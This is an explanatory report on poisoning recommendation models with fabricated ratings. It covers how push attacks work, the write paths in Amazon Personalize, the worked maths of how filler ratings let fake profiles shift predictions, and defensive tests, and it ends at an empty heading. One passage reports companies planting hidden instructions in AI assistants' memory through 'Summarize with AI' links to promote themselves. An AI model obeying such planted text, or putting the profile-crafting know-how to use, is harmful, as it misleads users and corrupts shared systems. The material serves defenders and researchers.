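# Poisoning a recommendation model with fabricated high ratings: how it works and how to defend against it

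## How recommendation models learn from ratings

A recommendation model is a program that predicts which items a particular person will like, such as books in an online shop, films on a streaming service or stories on a news site. It learns from records of what many people liked before. Data poisoning means adding false records so that the model learns something untrue, for instance that a book almost nobody has read is a favourite.

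Suppose an online bookshop trains its recommendation model on customer ratings every night. One evening, somebody uploads a file of several thousand ratings. Most are genuine, but a few hundred come from invented customers, who each give the top rating to the same obscure book. The next morning, the book appears among the suggestions of many real customers, including some who have never looked at anything like it. The fake ratings caused this without any change to the model's code.

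### The rating matrix

A recommendation model learns from a rating store, which may be a database, a cloud folder or a set of files. Its contents amount to one large table, called the rating matrix, with a row for each user and a column for each item. Each cell holds that user's rating of that item, or is empty if the user hasn't rated it.

Ratings can be explicit or implicit. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) define explicit feedback as opinions that users state deliberately, such as star ratings on Netflix or thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on a TiVo video recorder. The system infers implicit feedback from behaviour such as purchases, browsing, searches or mouse movements. Implicit feedback is plentiful but noisy, according to *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023), because a missing click need not mean dislike,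 as the user may never have seen the item.

*Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) points out that an outside attacker can't give a behaviour-based system a list of pages with ratings attached, and would need a software agent that browses the site in a planned way. An attacker who can write directly to the rating store doesn't need such an agent, because recorded clicks are stored as rows that the attacker can add like any others.

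Most of the rating matrix is empty. For *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms* (2001), Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues used 100,000 ratings from MovieLens, a film recommender their group ran for research. The matrix had 943 users and 1,682 films, so about 94% of its cells were empty, even though the researchers had excluded users with fewer than 20 ratings. The average film had about 59 ratings. Obscure films have far fewer, so a few dozen fabricated ratings could easily outnumber the real ones.

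Collaborative filtering predicts missing ratings from the ratings of many users, without needing any information about the items themselves. The main alternative, content filtering, does need that information. For example, Koren and colleagues describe how trained analysts scored each song for the internet radio service Pandora on hundreds of musical characteristics. Collaborative filtering avoids this work and can be used for very different kinds of items, but it leaves the model with no independent check on whether an item deserves its ratings.

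The model outputs either a predicted rating for a single item, on the same scale as the real ratings, or, more often, a top-N list. The list contains the N items with the highest predicted ratings among those the user has not yet bought or rated.

### Three ways to fill an empty cell

Three families of models recur in the research on poisoning. The invented matrix below, with ratings from 1 to 5, illustrates how they differ. Ana has not rated Book D or Book E, and the shop can recommend only one book to her.

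| | Book A | Book B | Book C | Book D | Book E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 5 | 1 | – | – |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Carla | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Dev | 1 | – | 5 | 1 | 5 |

User-based nearest neighbours compares users' rows of ratings. Ana and Ben both prefer Books A and B to Book C, while Carla and Dev have the opposite preference, so Ben is Ana's nearest neighbour. If the model copies his ratings, it predicts a 4 for Book D and a 2 for Book E, and recommends Book D. Real systems combine the ratings of several neighbours. In an example from Koren and colleagues, Joe likes three films, and the system finds three other people who liked them too. All three people also liked *Saving Private Ryan*, so the system recommends it first, followed by *Dune*, which two of them liked.

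Item-based nearest neighbours compares columns instead. Ben, Carla and Dev each gave Book D the same rating as Book A, and Book E the same rating as Book C. The model therefore uses Ana's ratings of Books A and C to predict a 5 for Book D and a 1 for Book E. Sarwar and colleagues favoured this approach mainly for speed. Finding neighbours among millions of users while a customer waits is slow. Similarities between items change little from day to day, so a system can compute them in advance and keep only a short list of the closest items for each item.

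Matrix factorisation gives every user and every item a few numbers, called factors, rather than comparing rows or columns directly. It chooses them so that multiplying a user's numbers by an item's numbers comes close to the ratings already in the matrix. One factor is enough here. Ana gets 1, Ben 0.5, Carla −0.5 and Dev −1, while Books A, B and D get 2 and Books C and E get −2. Adding 3 to the product of the user's number and the book's number reproduces every rating in the table. For Ana, this gives 3 + 1 × (−2) = 1 for Book E and 5 for Book D. Perhaps A, B and D are crime novels and the other two are about gardening, but the model derived the factor from the ratings alone.

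Real models use more factors, typically 20 to 100 according to Koren and colleagues, and find them by trial and correction. In one common procedure, the program goes through the known ratings one at a time, predicts each, measures the error and slightly adjusts the user's and the item's numbers to reduce it. It also penalises large numbers to keep the model from merely memorising the data. An invented rating changes the item's numbers just as a genuine one would. Koren and colleagues named adversarial users among the reasons a model might give some ratings less weight than others.

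All three families leave Book E out of Ana's list. To add it, an attacker has to change how Ana compares with other users, how Book E compares with other books, or the factors. Rows of fabricated ratings can in principle change any of these.

### Retraining

Item similarities and factors are computed from the whole rating matrix, and most services do not recompute them every time a rating arrives. They train at intervals and use the last finished model to make recommendations between runs. A change to the stored ratings therefore affects what users see only after the next training run.

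Amazon Personalize is a commercial service that trains and hosts recommendation models for other companies. Its models learn from a bulk upload only after the next training, according to *How new data influences real-time recommendations* by Amazon Web Services (AWS). Full retraining happens every seven days by default, according to AWS's *Maintaining recommendation relevance*. Each full retraining of one of the service's ready-made recommenders builds entirely new models from all the data in the customer's datasets, and the old model keeps working until the new one is ready. For models that customers configure themselves, they can choose any interval from 1 to 30 days. The bookshop whose list changed overnight must have been on a daily schedule, which is plausible because the example configuration in AWS's *Creating and maintaining solutions* runs a full training every day at 00:30 UTC.

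On a weekly schedule, this delay may give the defender several days to inspect an upload before it affects what users see. It also slows recovery, because deleting bad rows does not repair a model already trained on them. The poisoned model stays in service until the next full training run finishes, and if nobody finds the rows, every later run uses them again.

Some recommenders can use new data without this delay. Classic user-based nearest neighbours consults the entire user-item database for each prediction, as Sarwar and colleagues describe, so a new row can affect recommendations immediately. In Personalize, some configurations immediately use a customer's live clicks to choose recommendations for that same customer. A "trending now" feature re-evaluates the interaction data every two hours, and some models start trying out newly added items after a two-hourly update, before any full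 retraining. A team that runs features like these cannot assume that new data will affect recommendations only after scheduled training.

### What poisoning can aim at

An attacker may want to promote an item, demote one, or damage the whole system. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) group the first two aims as targeted manipulation and suggest that the attackers are typically vendors of individual products. They call the third aim system degradation, where the attacker wants to make every recommendation worse and is often a competitor of the platform. Burke and colleagues adopted the existing terms "push" for promoting an item and "nuke" for demoting one.

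Attacks that degrade recommendations everywhere are in one respect easier to defend against, because the damage is hard to overlook. According to *Spattack* (2025), targeted attacks are typically stealthier and more harmful in practice, since they can bias what users see without anyone noticing.

The aims of promoting and demoting items overlap somewhat, because a top-N list has a fixed number of places and an item that enters it pushes another out. Sometimes the attacker wants to displace particular items. Burke and colleagues describe an author who wants her book recommended ahead of its rivals in the same genre, which means promoting one title and demoting several others at once.

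The rest of this report covers push attacks, also known as shilling or profile injection. The target item is the item the attacker wants recommended. A fabricated profile is an invented user's set of ratings, including a high one for the target item. Attackers can also promote an item by tampering with the training computation instead of the data. Wang and colleagues find this mainly in decentralised systems, where users' devices do part of the training, and consider it largely infeasible where the operator trains the model centrally.

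### Measuring an attack

The size of an attack is usually given as a poisoning ratio, which is the number of fabricated profiles divided by the number of genuine users. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) use it in *IndirectAD* as their main measure of the effort an attack takes. On a platform with one million users, a ratio of 1% means 10,000 fake accounts, and 0.05% means 500. The same ratio can represent very different amounts of work depending on the number of users, and in the MovieLens matrix of 943 users, 1% is nine profiles.

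Two measures describe the effect on the target item. Prediction shift is the average change the attack causes in the item's predicted rating. If the attack raises the predictions for three users from 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 2.5 and 4.5, the changes are 1, 0.5 and 1.5, and the prediction shift is 1. Hit ratio is the share of genuine users whose top-N list contains the target item. If the item appears in the top 20 for 30 of 1,000 genuine users, the hit ratio is 3%, written as HR@20 = 3%.

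Hit ratio measures the attacker's goal more closely than the change in predicted rating does. Burke and colleagues, citing earlier work by Lam and Riedl, note that a higher predicted rating may have little or no effect on users if the item still doesn't reach the top of the list. A rise from 1.5 to 3.5 is large, but it doesn't help the attacker if every item on the list scores above 4. Hit ratio doesn't distinguish first place from twentieth, however, so Mao and colleagues also report how highly the target item ranks. A hit ratio after an attack is also hard to interpret without the one before it, because the model may already have been recommending the item to some users.

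The last measure, mean absolute error, gauges the model's general accuracy. The tester holds back some genuine ratings from training, has the model predict them, and averages the sizes of the errors. Predictions of 4, 3 and 5 for true ratings of 5, 3 and 3 are off by 1, 0 and 2, so the mean absolute error is 1. On the MovieLens data, Sarwar and colleagues measured 0.726 for their item-based method when it used all item similarities, and 0.738 when it used only the 50 closest items for each film.

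Mean absolute error, which operators watch to check that the model is working well, does a poor job of revealing push attacks. Suppose a tester holds back 20,000 ratings, a fifth of the MovieLens set, and ten of them are for the target item. If an attack makes each of those ten predictions worse by two stars and leaves the rest alone, the mean absolute error rises by 20 divided by 20,000, or 0.001, which is a twelfth of the difference between Sarwar's two settings.

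## Who can write to the ratings, and when an attack is feasible

Accuracy figures give little warning of a push attack, so a defender does better to start by identifying who could add or change ratings. In the bookshop example, the attacker uploaded a file instead of using the website's rating form, so the form's protections made no difference.

### The write paths

A write path is any route by which a rating reaches training. A reliable way to list them is to start at the training job and work backwards. Which tables or files does it read, which programs and people can write to those, and where do those programs get their own data? The search ends at a person or an outside organisation. Most recommenders have some version of the six paths below. (A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to stop software from filling in forms, and an API is an interface through which programs exchange data.)

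| Path | What an attacker needs | Checks that usually apply |
|---|---|---|
| Rating form | An account for each fabricated profile, or genuine customers who take payment | Registration, CAPTCHAs, rate limits; the site's server fills in the user and the time |
| Event API | A key or browser session with permission to send events | Field formats; the user's identity only if the company's server supplies it |
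| Bulk upload | Permission to write to the folder or table that the import reads | Column names and data types |
| Partner feed | The partner's key, or a dishonest partner | The key, plus any tests in the job that receives the data |
| Pipeline job | Control of the job's code, its inputs or its permissions | Code review, if the team reviews data jobs at all |
| Administrator | An administrator's login or cooperation | Sign-in controls and logs |

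Partner feeds and pipeline jobs are easy to leave out when listing who can write to the ratings. A partner might be a second bookshop that shares its customers' ratings. Its registration checks matter as much as the first shop's, because anyone who opens fake accounts with the partner can get fabricated ratings into the shared data. Pipeline jobs are the programs that clean, merge and convert ratings before training. A script that restores backups may run only once a year, but it can write to the whole store.

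### Amazon Personalize as a worked example

Amazon Personalize has most of these paths. It is still a current product, and Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026) does not list it among the frozen or closing services.

The customer first uploads the ratings as one or more CSV files to a bucket, a storage area in Amazon's S3 service. The customer then starts an import job, giving it the location of the files and a service role, which is a set of permissions that Personalize takes on while it works for that customer. According to AWS's *CreateDatasetImportJob*, Personalize reads the files under this role and makes its own copy of them. Deleting a poisoned file from the bucket after the import therefore doesn't remove its rows from the training data.

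An import needs the GetObject permission on the bucket to read files and ListBucket to see which files are there. Batch workflows, which produce recommendations for many users at once and save them as files, also need PutObject, according to AWS's *Giving Amazon Personalize access to Amazon S3 resources*. PutObject lets its holder add files and overwrite existing ones. Exporting a dataset requires PutObject and ListBucket.

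In AWS's sample policies, each of these permissions covers the entire bucket. A company that uses one bucket and one role for everything therefore gives that role write access to its training data, although importing never requires it. Outsiders can't use the role directly, because only Personalize can. But an employee who is allowed to start batch or export jobs under the role can choose where the output goes, and a mistyped path could put files among the training data. Using a separate output bucket with its own role prevents this.

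These policies cover only what Personalize itself may do. The permission most useful to an attacker belongs to whoever delivers the CSV files, which may be a nightly program, an analyst or a partner. Under AWS's *Security in Amazon Personalize*, the customer is responsible for configuring that access, and AWS is responsible for the underlying infrastructure.

What a person with this permission can do depends partly on how the customer set up the import. If the job points to a single file, an attacker has to alter or replace that file. If it points to a folder, adding a file is enough, because Personalize reads the CSV files at the folder's first level, according to AWS's *Importing bulk data into Amazon Personalize with a dataset import job*. By default, each job replaces all data from earlier bulk imports, so genuine rows missing from the new files disappear from the training data. Events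 that the service recorded individually stay. The customer can choose to append new rows instead, but the job then needs at least 1,000 new interactions. That minimum hardly hinders an attacker whose few hundred rows are imported with a day's worth of genuine ones.

Personalize checks the format of the files. The import errors that AWS describes include a timestamp of the wrong type and a missing column, and a correctly formatted row from an invented customer causes neither error.

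Ratings can also arrive through the event API, in PutEvents calls that each contain up to ten events. The caller supplies the user ID as ordinary text and may leave it out, according to AWS's *PutEvents*. The rating can go in the eventValue field. The timestamp, as AWS's *Event* defines it, comes from the client, meaning the device or program that sent the event. None of these fields proves that the named user gave the rating.

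How much this matters depends on whether the call comes from the shop's server or the user's browser. If the server makes it, the server can take the user ID from the login session and ignore any ID in the browser's request. AWS also offers a library that sends events straight from the browser. According to AWS's *Personalized recommendations*, a shop using this library gives the app's users permission to call PutEvents, and code in the web page fills in the user ID. The sample permission restricts users to one event tracker, the channel that receives a site's events, but not to their own ID. Someone able to edit the request could probably send ratings under another user's ID.

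Apps that serve visitors without a login need even more care. Amazon Cognito can give these visitors temporary credentials, and AWS's *AmazonCognitoUnAuthedIdentitiesSessionPolicy* sets an upper limit on what those credentials permit. That limit includes every Personalize action, so only the role that the customer writes for guests keeps them from sending events. AWS's *Security best practices for Amazon Cognito identity pools* advises giving guests only the permissions that the customer would give to anyone on the internet.

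Convenient defaults can widen write access to the ratings. The sample policy in AWS's *Giving Amazon Personalize permission to access your resources* allows every Personalize action on every resource. A team that reuses it for its own programs lets each of them start imports and send events. According to AWS's *Recording real-time item interaction events*, a program that forwards events through AWS Lambda, a service for running small pieces of code, needs permission to call PutEvents on all resources rather than on one tracker. Since April 2023, customers have also been able to import data from more than 40 sources through a preparation tool called SageMaker Data Wrangler, according to AWS's *Document history for Amazon Personalize*, and each source they connect is another way to write to the data.

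### Opening accounts compared with writing to the store

Researchers who study push attacks often assume that the attacker can only add new users and their ratings. Lam and Riedl (2004) made this assumption in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*. They acknowledged that password cracking, system hacking and bribery were possible but put them outside the paper's scope. They also assumed that the attacker couldn't see the rating matrix, only broad statistics about it and other public data.

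Later work mostly describes attackers in the same way. In 2025, Mao and colleagues still measured an attack's effort by the number of fake accounts it needs. Wang and colleagues' survey includes attackers who tamper with training on users' own devices, but that doesn't give them write access to a central store either. The published estimates of the effort an attack takes may therefore be too high for an attacker who can write to the store.

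Lam and Riedl list several factors that make an attack harder, including the number of new users and ratings it needs, obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, and the effort of learning about the system. An attacker with write access to the ratings store avoids the obstacles at registration and can add more users and ratings with almost no effort.

The work an attack takes depends heavily on how ratings are submitted. Lam and Riedl added between 25 and 100 fake users, each of whom rated every film. In the MovieLens matrix of 1,682 films, 100 such users would need 168,200 ratings, more than the 100,000 genuine ones. Through a rating form, an attacker would have to open 100 accounts and submit all those ratings without hitting a rate limit. The event API would take 16,820 calls of ten events each. A bulk upload would take one file of a few megabytes.

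A rating form normally records the time on the server, so a hundred accounts that all rate a book in one night leave a visible cluster. Someone who writes rows directly can invent the timestamps. So can a caller of the event API in Personalize, because the caller supplies the time.

Account holders can add ratings and perhaps change their own, but they can't change other people's. Someone with write access to the ratings store may be able to lower or delete a rival book's ratings, or add a top rating for the target to the profile of a real customer with years of history. Adding ratings to real customers' profiles creates no new users, so the poisoning ratio, which counts fabricated profiles, would be zero, and a defender who models only fake accounts would miss the attack.

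An attacker with write access still needs the false rows to change the model's predictions, and those rows remain in the store, where a defender can examine them. The table shows what each level of access allows, using Personalize's import modes for the bulk paths.

| Access | What becomes possible | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts on the site | Ratings from the attacker's own accounts, within the site's limits | Choosing timestamps; touching other users' ratings |
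| Direct calls to the event API | Many ratings sent by a program, with a chosen time and, if nobody checks it, another user's ID | Removing earlier ratings |
| Adding files to an import folder, append mode | Any number of invented users; extra ratings under real users' IDs | Removing ratings from earlier imports |
| Overwriting import files, replacement mode | The same, plus changing or deleting genuine ratings from bulk imports | Events that the service recorded individually |
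| Starting import and training jobs | Choosing which files enter training, when, and in which mode | Editing the files, without a separate write permission |
| Administrator rights | All of the above, plus changing permissions and possibly logs | Copies of data and logs that somebody else controls |

### Testing the conditions of feasibility

An attacker needs permission to write ratings and a later training run that uses them. Other conditions make an attack easier to carry out or harder to stop. A defender can test all these conditions on an isolated copy of the system, with invented users and items.

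To test write permission, the tester lists every person, program and key with access to each path, tries a harmless write with each one, and checks whether its owner needs that ability. Buckets open to the public are the worst case. The security company Datadog's rule *Bedrock custom models should not train from publicly accessible s3 buckets* automatically checks for this fault in Amazon Bedrock, a service for building on large AI models, because unauthorised users might modify the data or inject their own. A public bucket of ratings has the same weakness.

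The tester can then check whether the system ties each row to a logged-in user. They can sign in as one invented user and send a rating under another's ID, then import a row for a user who has no account. If both rows reach the training data, the system isn't checking who gave a rating. Checking only that the user exists would still let an attacker use real customers' IDs. For stronger protection, the system needs evidence that this user gave this rating, which can come from signatures and reconciliation with the site's own records. Even this doesn't stop somebody who opens accounts and rates through the normal form.

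To check whether a model retrains automatically without review, the tester follows a marked row from upload to recommendation and notes every step that a person has to approve. Personalize has few such steps by default, because its weekly retraining starts automatically.

Where customers configure their own models, however, automatic deployment of the latest version is off by default, according to AWS's *CampaignConfig*. Somebody has to deploy each new version by hand and can review it first. If the customer turns automatic deployment on, AWS says the model trained each week goes live automatically. A manual review helps only if the reviewer looks at more than the model's accuracy.

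Counting each item's ratings shows which items would be easy targets, since a few fabricated ratings can outweigh a small number of genuine ones. The full set of ratings can also be small. Amazon Personalize will train on as few as 1,000 interactions and 25 users with at least two interactions each, although AWS recommends 50,000 interactions from 1,000 such users. A single fabricated profile gives a poisoning ratio of 4% with 25 genuine users and 0.1% with 1,000. A service is therefore easier to poison at launch than after it has gained users.

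The attacker also needs to know the target's item ID, the rating scale and, for a bulk upload, the file layout. Knowing which items are popular helps make the fabricated profiles resemble real ones. S3 grants read and write access separately, so a tester should check which keys with write access also have read access. Removing unnecessary read access is worthwhile but offers limited protection, because item IDs often appear in web addresses and bestseller lists show which items are popular.

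When one supplier runs recommendations for many companies and trains a single model on all their ratings, a dishonest customer can influence its competitors' recommendations with its own legitimate upload key. To check that customers are kept separate, a tester can set up two fictitious customers, try to write ratings to one with the other's credentials, and see whether one customer's ratings change the recommendations shown to the other's users.

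Each Personalize customer trains on its own datasets, but the "confused deputy problem" is still a risk. This is when someone without permission gets a more privileged service to act for them. AWS tells customers to adjust the service role to prevent this, but its sample bucket policies grant access to Personalize as a whole, without a condition that limits access to work for the customer's own account. Adding that condition would be a sensible precaution, particularly where the policy includes PutObject.

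### Documented cases

There appears to be no confirmed public case of somebody poisoning a commercial recommender by writing directly to its rating store. This is only weak evidence that such stores are safe, because a company that discovers altered ratings has little reason to announce it, and many may never discover them. Lam and Riedl, whose group ran MovieLens, worried that their system might already be under a successful attack without their knowing. Several incidents and demonstrations partly resemble this kind of attack.

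The earliest cases involve Amazon's shop. According to Lam and Riedl, Amazon had found at least twice by 2004 that its recommenders were open to some abuse. These recommenders then ranged from lists and reviews that customers wrote to automatic suggestions based on browsing and purchases. The cases concern a real commercial recommender, but Lam and Riedl don't mention anyone gaining access to Amazon's stored data, so the cases are better evidence of a motive than of that data being poisoned.

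*Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013) showed that an outsider could add false entries to a person's own history on YouTube, Amazon and Google. When a logged-in user visited a page the attacker controlled, hidden requests made the user's browser view or search for items the attacker had chosen. The service recorded this as the user's own behaviour and adjusted what it showed them. The attacker needed no fake accounts, and a login check would have accepted the requests because they came from a real user's logged-in browser. The researchers demonstrated the effect on one user's results at a time and didn't show that it changed a shared model for everyone else.

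In September 2023, the security company Wiz disclosed that Microsoft's AI researchers had published a cloud storage link whose access token opened the whole storage account instead of only the intended files. The token let anyone with the link overwrite and delete files as well as read them. The account held AI models and employees' backups, not ratings, and neither company reported any tampering. If the same mistake had exposed a store of ratings, anyone who found the link could have overwritten training data.

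The most recent case has the clearest commercial motive. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were planting instructions in the memory of AI assistants, the notes that an assistant stores and can use in later, unrelated conversations. Some websites had a "Summarize with AI" button whose link opened the user's assistant with a hidden request to treat the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, the researchers found 50 different prompts like this from 31 organisations in 14 industries, according to Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you*. Microsoft called the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Like a push attack, it uses false stored data to promote a product. But it works without retraining a model and affects only the person whose assistant stored the entry, while false rows in a shared rating store can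 change recommendations for many users after the next training run.

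## How a fabricated high rating changes a recommendation

A fabricated top rating for the target item can raise the item's predicted rating by more than a star, leave it unchanged, or even lower it, depending on the model and on what else the fabricated profile contains.

### User-based neighbours

Lam and Riedl tested a user-based model that MovieLens had used for several years. To predict Alice's rating of a book, it calculates

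predicted rating = Alice's mean rating + Σ(weight × deviation) ÷ Σ(weight)

where both sums run over Alice's neighbours. A neighbour's weight is the correlation between that person's ratings and Alice's, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The deviation is the neighbour's rating of the book minus the neighbour's own mean rating. A 4 from somebody who gives everything a 4 therefore counts as 0, and a 4 from somebody who averages 2.5 counts as +1.5.

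Suppose Alice's mean rating is 3 and two genuine neighbours have rated the target item. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.6, and their deviations are −1 and −0.5. The weighted sum is −0.8 − 0.3 = −1.1. Dividing by the total weight of 1.4 gives −0.79, and adding this to Alice's mean gives a prediction of 2.21.

Now an attacker adds three fabricated profiles, each with a weight of 0.7 and a deviation of +1.5. They add 3.15 to the weighted sum and 2.1 to the total weight, so the prediction becomes 3 + 2.05 ÷ 3.5 = 3.59. The genuine neighbours' ratings haven't changed, but they now carry only 40% of the weight.

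Each further profile raises the prediction less than the one before. If the last book on Alice's top-N list has a predicted rating of 4.2, the attacker needs 14 such profiles to overtake it. The prediction can't rise above 4.5, however many profiles the attacker adds, because the model averages the deviations and none exceeds +1.5.

Averaging over more neighbours helps only if the extra neighbours are genuine. In a small worked example from Burke and colleagues, the fabricated profiles copy real users' ratings, and two of Alice's three nearest neighbours are fake. Lam and Riedl repeated some of their experiments with 500 neighbours instead of 20 and found the larger neighbourhood slightly easier to attack.

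Lam and Riedl's model selects Alice's neighbourhood from users who have rated the target book. It discards those with a weight below 0.1 and takes the 20 most similar. If only seven genuine users have rated the book, at least 13 places are free, and any fabricated profile that meets the threshold can take one. But if hundreds of people have rated it, 20 of them may well resemble Alice more closely than the fabricated profiles do. In that case, the fabricated profiles are left out and her prediction doesn't change.

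*Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a stricter order of selection. The model first finds the users nearest to Alice, whatever they have rated, and only then checks which of them rated the target. A fabricated profile must therefore displace a real neighbour even when the target has no ratings. If it does, it can have a large effect, because this model adds up weight × rating without subtracting each user's mean or dividing by the total weight. Three profiles, each with a weight of 0.7 and a rating of 5, add 10.5 points to the target's score, and only the number of neighbours limits the sum.

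### Why a high rating needs filler ratings

A fabricated profile that contains only a 5 for the target item fails in Lam and Riedl's model. It has no rated items in common with Alice, so the model can't calculate a correlation and the profile never becomes her neighbour. Even if it did, its deviation for the target would be 0 because its mean rating is also 5.

Filler ratings solve both problems. They give the profile rated items in common with Alice, and the lower ones reduce its mean rating. The deviation of +1.5 in the example requires a mean rating of 3.5.

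A handful of filler ratings is usually too few. Two people who agree on three films may do so by chance, so practical systems scale a correlation down when it is based on few shared items. Lam and Riedl's model multiplies it by n/50, where n is the number of items both users have rated, capped at 50. With five shared items, even a perfect correlation shrinks to 0.1, the model's minimum weight. The weight of 0.7 in the example needs at least 35 shared items.

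An attacker who picks items at random needs many ratings to reach that number. In the MovieLens matrix of 1,682 films, the average user has rated about 106. A profile with 100 randomly chosen filler ratings would share about six of them with such a user, and sharing 35 would take roughly 555. This is why Lam and Riedl's fabricated users rated every film, though Lam and Riedl admit that an operator could easily spot such profiles. An attacker who chooses films that most people have rated needs fewer ratings.

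Many researchers therefore divide the other items in a profile into *selected items*, which the attacker picks for a purpose, and the rest, which are filler items in a narrower sense. According to *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems* (2021), the selected items connect the profile to as many real users as possible, while the filler items mainly disguise it. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) uses the same division and notes that the filler items may differ between fake users so that the profiles look less alike.

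### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation has no neighbourhood to enter, so every rating of the target item affects the result. The size of the effect follows from the calculation that sets the item's factors. Take a model with one factor. Let v be the target's factor, uᵢ the factor of user i, and rᵢ that user's rating minus the overall mean. Holding the users' factors fixed, training chooses the v that minimises

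Σ(rᵢ − uᵢv)² + λv²

The first part is the squared error over everyone who rated the item. The second is the penalty on large numbers, and λ sets its strength. At the minimum the slope is zero:

−2Σuᵢ(rᵢ − uᵢv) + 2λv = 0

Solving for v gives

v = Σuᵢrᵢ ÷ (λ + Σuᵢ²)

With several factors, v and uᵢ become lists of numbers and the division becomes a matrix inverse, v = (λI + Σuᵢuᵢᵀ)⁻¹Σrᵢuᵢ, but the logic is the same. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) write the condition for v with one sum over genuine users and another over fabricated ones. The two sums have the same form, so a fabricated rating affects v in the same way as a real one.

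Suppose the overall mean is 3, λ is 1 and every user's factor is 1. The formula then subtracts the mean from each of the item's ratings, adds up the results and divides by one more than the number of ratings. Four genuine users have each given the target item a 2, which is −1 after subtracting the mean. The item's factor is −4 ÷ (1 + 4) = −0.80, and its predicted rating is 3 − 0.80 = 2.20. Eight fabricated users then each give it a 5, which is +2 after subtracting the mean. The factor becomes (−4 + 16) ÷ (1 + 12) = +0.92, and the predicted rating rises to 3.92.

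If 400 genuine users had given the same low rating, the factor would start at −400 ÷ 401 = −1.00. The same eight fabricated ratings would move it to −384 ÷ 409 = −0.94 and raise the prediction from 2.00 to 2.06. To reach +0.92, the attacker would need about 715 fabricated ratings instead of eight.

The example gives every user the same factor, so everyone's prediction changes in the same way, but real users differ. For a user with a factor of −1, whose taste is the opposite of the others', the eight ratings would have lowered the prediction from 3.80 to 2.08. A push attack can thus stop the system from recommending the item to the people most likely to enjoy it, and an operator who averages the effect over all users may underestimate how much has changed.

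### Refitting the users' factors

So far the fabricated users have kept a factor of 1, but a real training run calculates their factors too. One common method, alternating minimisation, updates the items while holding the users fixed, then updates the users while holding the items fixed, and repeats. The formula for a user mirrors the one for an item. A fabricated user who has rated only the target gets

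u = rv ÷ (λ + v²)

A fabricated user's factor depends entirely on the target item's factor. Suppose the item's factor is still −0.80 from the four genuine ratings when the model first fits the eight fabricated users. Each of them gets a factor of 2 × (−0.80) ÷ 1.64 = −0.98, so the model fits their top ratings by giving them the opposite taste to the genuine users. If the genuine users' factors stay at 1 because they have rated many other things, the next update moves the item's factor to −1.55. The prediction for the genuine users then falls from 2.20 to 1.45, which makes the item less likely to be recommended to them.

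The outcome depends on the starting values. If the fabricated users start near 1, the first update moves the item to about +0.92 and the next leaves the users near 1, so the attack works. An attacker using profiles with a single rating would be relying on lucky starting values.

Filler ratings remove most of that uncertainty. Suppose each fabricated user also has 20 ratings of +1 for items with a factor of 1, as a genuine user might. Even if the target's factor starts at −0.80, the fabricated user's factor is (20 − 1.6) ÷ (1 + 20 + 0.64) = 0.85. The model can no longer fit the high rating by giving the fabricated users different tastes, so the target's factor moves to +0.89 instead. The prediction for the genuine users is then 3.89, almost as high as when the fabricated users' factors stayed at 1.

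Many factorisation models also give each item a bias, a number added to every user's prediction for that item. The bias acts like an item factor for which every user's matching factor is 1, so even a lone high rating raises it. These models usually fit a bias for each user too, which absorbs part of an isolated 5 by treating its author as a generous rater. A defender testing a factorisation model should try profiles with and without filler ratings, because the effect of filler depends on how the model is built.

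### Thinly rated items

In both user-based models and matrix factorisation, items with few ratings should be the easiest to push. Lam and Riedl's experiments, which attacked 22 films with between 0 and 2,654 ratings, partly support this. In the user-based model, unpopular films were easy to push, and the number of ratings explained most of the variation in how much more often a film appeared in users' top 40 (r² = 0.874). But the number of ratings had little to do with how far the predicted ratings moved, and in the item-based model it had little to do with the top 40 either. It may have had little effect on predicted ratings in the user-based model because the fabricated users had rated every film, so they could compete for places in the neighbourhood even when the target was popular.

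New items are at particular risk because they start with no ratings and, as Lam and Riedl point out, often sell at a premium. The researchers suggest seeding them with ratings from a trusted source, such as professional critics, which gives the attacker more ratings to outweigh in the factorisation formula. A larger λ also helps: with λ at 10 instead of 1, the eight fabricated ratings move the item only to +0.55. However, the stronger penalty equally holds back a new book that real readers love.

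The effect on an item with few ratings can also persist after the fabricated profiles are removed. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which people's own ratings moved towards the predictions they saw, even when the researchers had manipulated those predictions. If that happens during an attack, some of the first genuine ratings the item receives will be too high. These ratings come from real customers and remain in the data after the operator deletes the fabricated profiles.

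### Item-based neighbours

An item-based model uses the fabricated ratings in a different place. Its formula is

predicted rating = Σ(similarity × Alice's rating) ÷ Σ(similarity)

and the sums run over the items Alice has rated that are most similar to the target. The ratings in this formula are all her own. A fabricated 5 never enters the average, and the prediction can't exceed the highest rating that Alice gave to any of those items. The attacker can only change the similarities.

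Suppose the target is a gardening book. Alice has rated a crime novel 5 and another gardening book 1. The target's similarity is 0.1 to the crime novel and 0.9 to the other gardening book, so her predicted rating for the target is (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) ÷ 1.0 = 1.4. If fabricated profiles change the similarities to 0.7 and 0.3, the predicted rating rises to 3.8.

Changing the similarities between items is harder than joining a user's neighbourhood. Burke and colleagues explain that the attacker controls every rating in a fabricated user's row, but can only add ratings to an item's column, which also contains everyone else's.

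Item-based models commonly measure the similarity between two items with the adjusted cosine. For each user who has rated both items, the model subtracts the user's mean rating from each rating and multiplies the results. It then adds up these products and scales the sum to lie between −1 and 1. A user who rates both items well above their own mean, or both well below it, raises the similarity, while a user who likes one and dislikes the other lowers it. Ratings close to the user's mean contribute almost nothing, so a fabricated profile's effect depends largely on how far its ratings are from its own mean.

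### The four classic profile types

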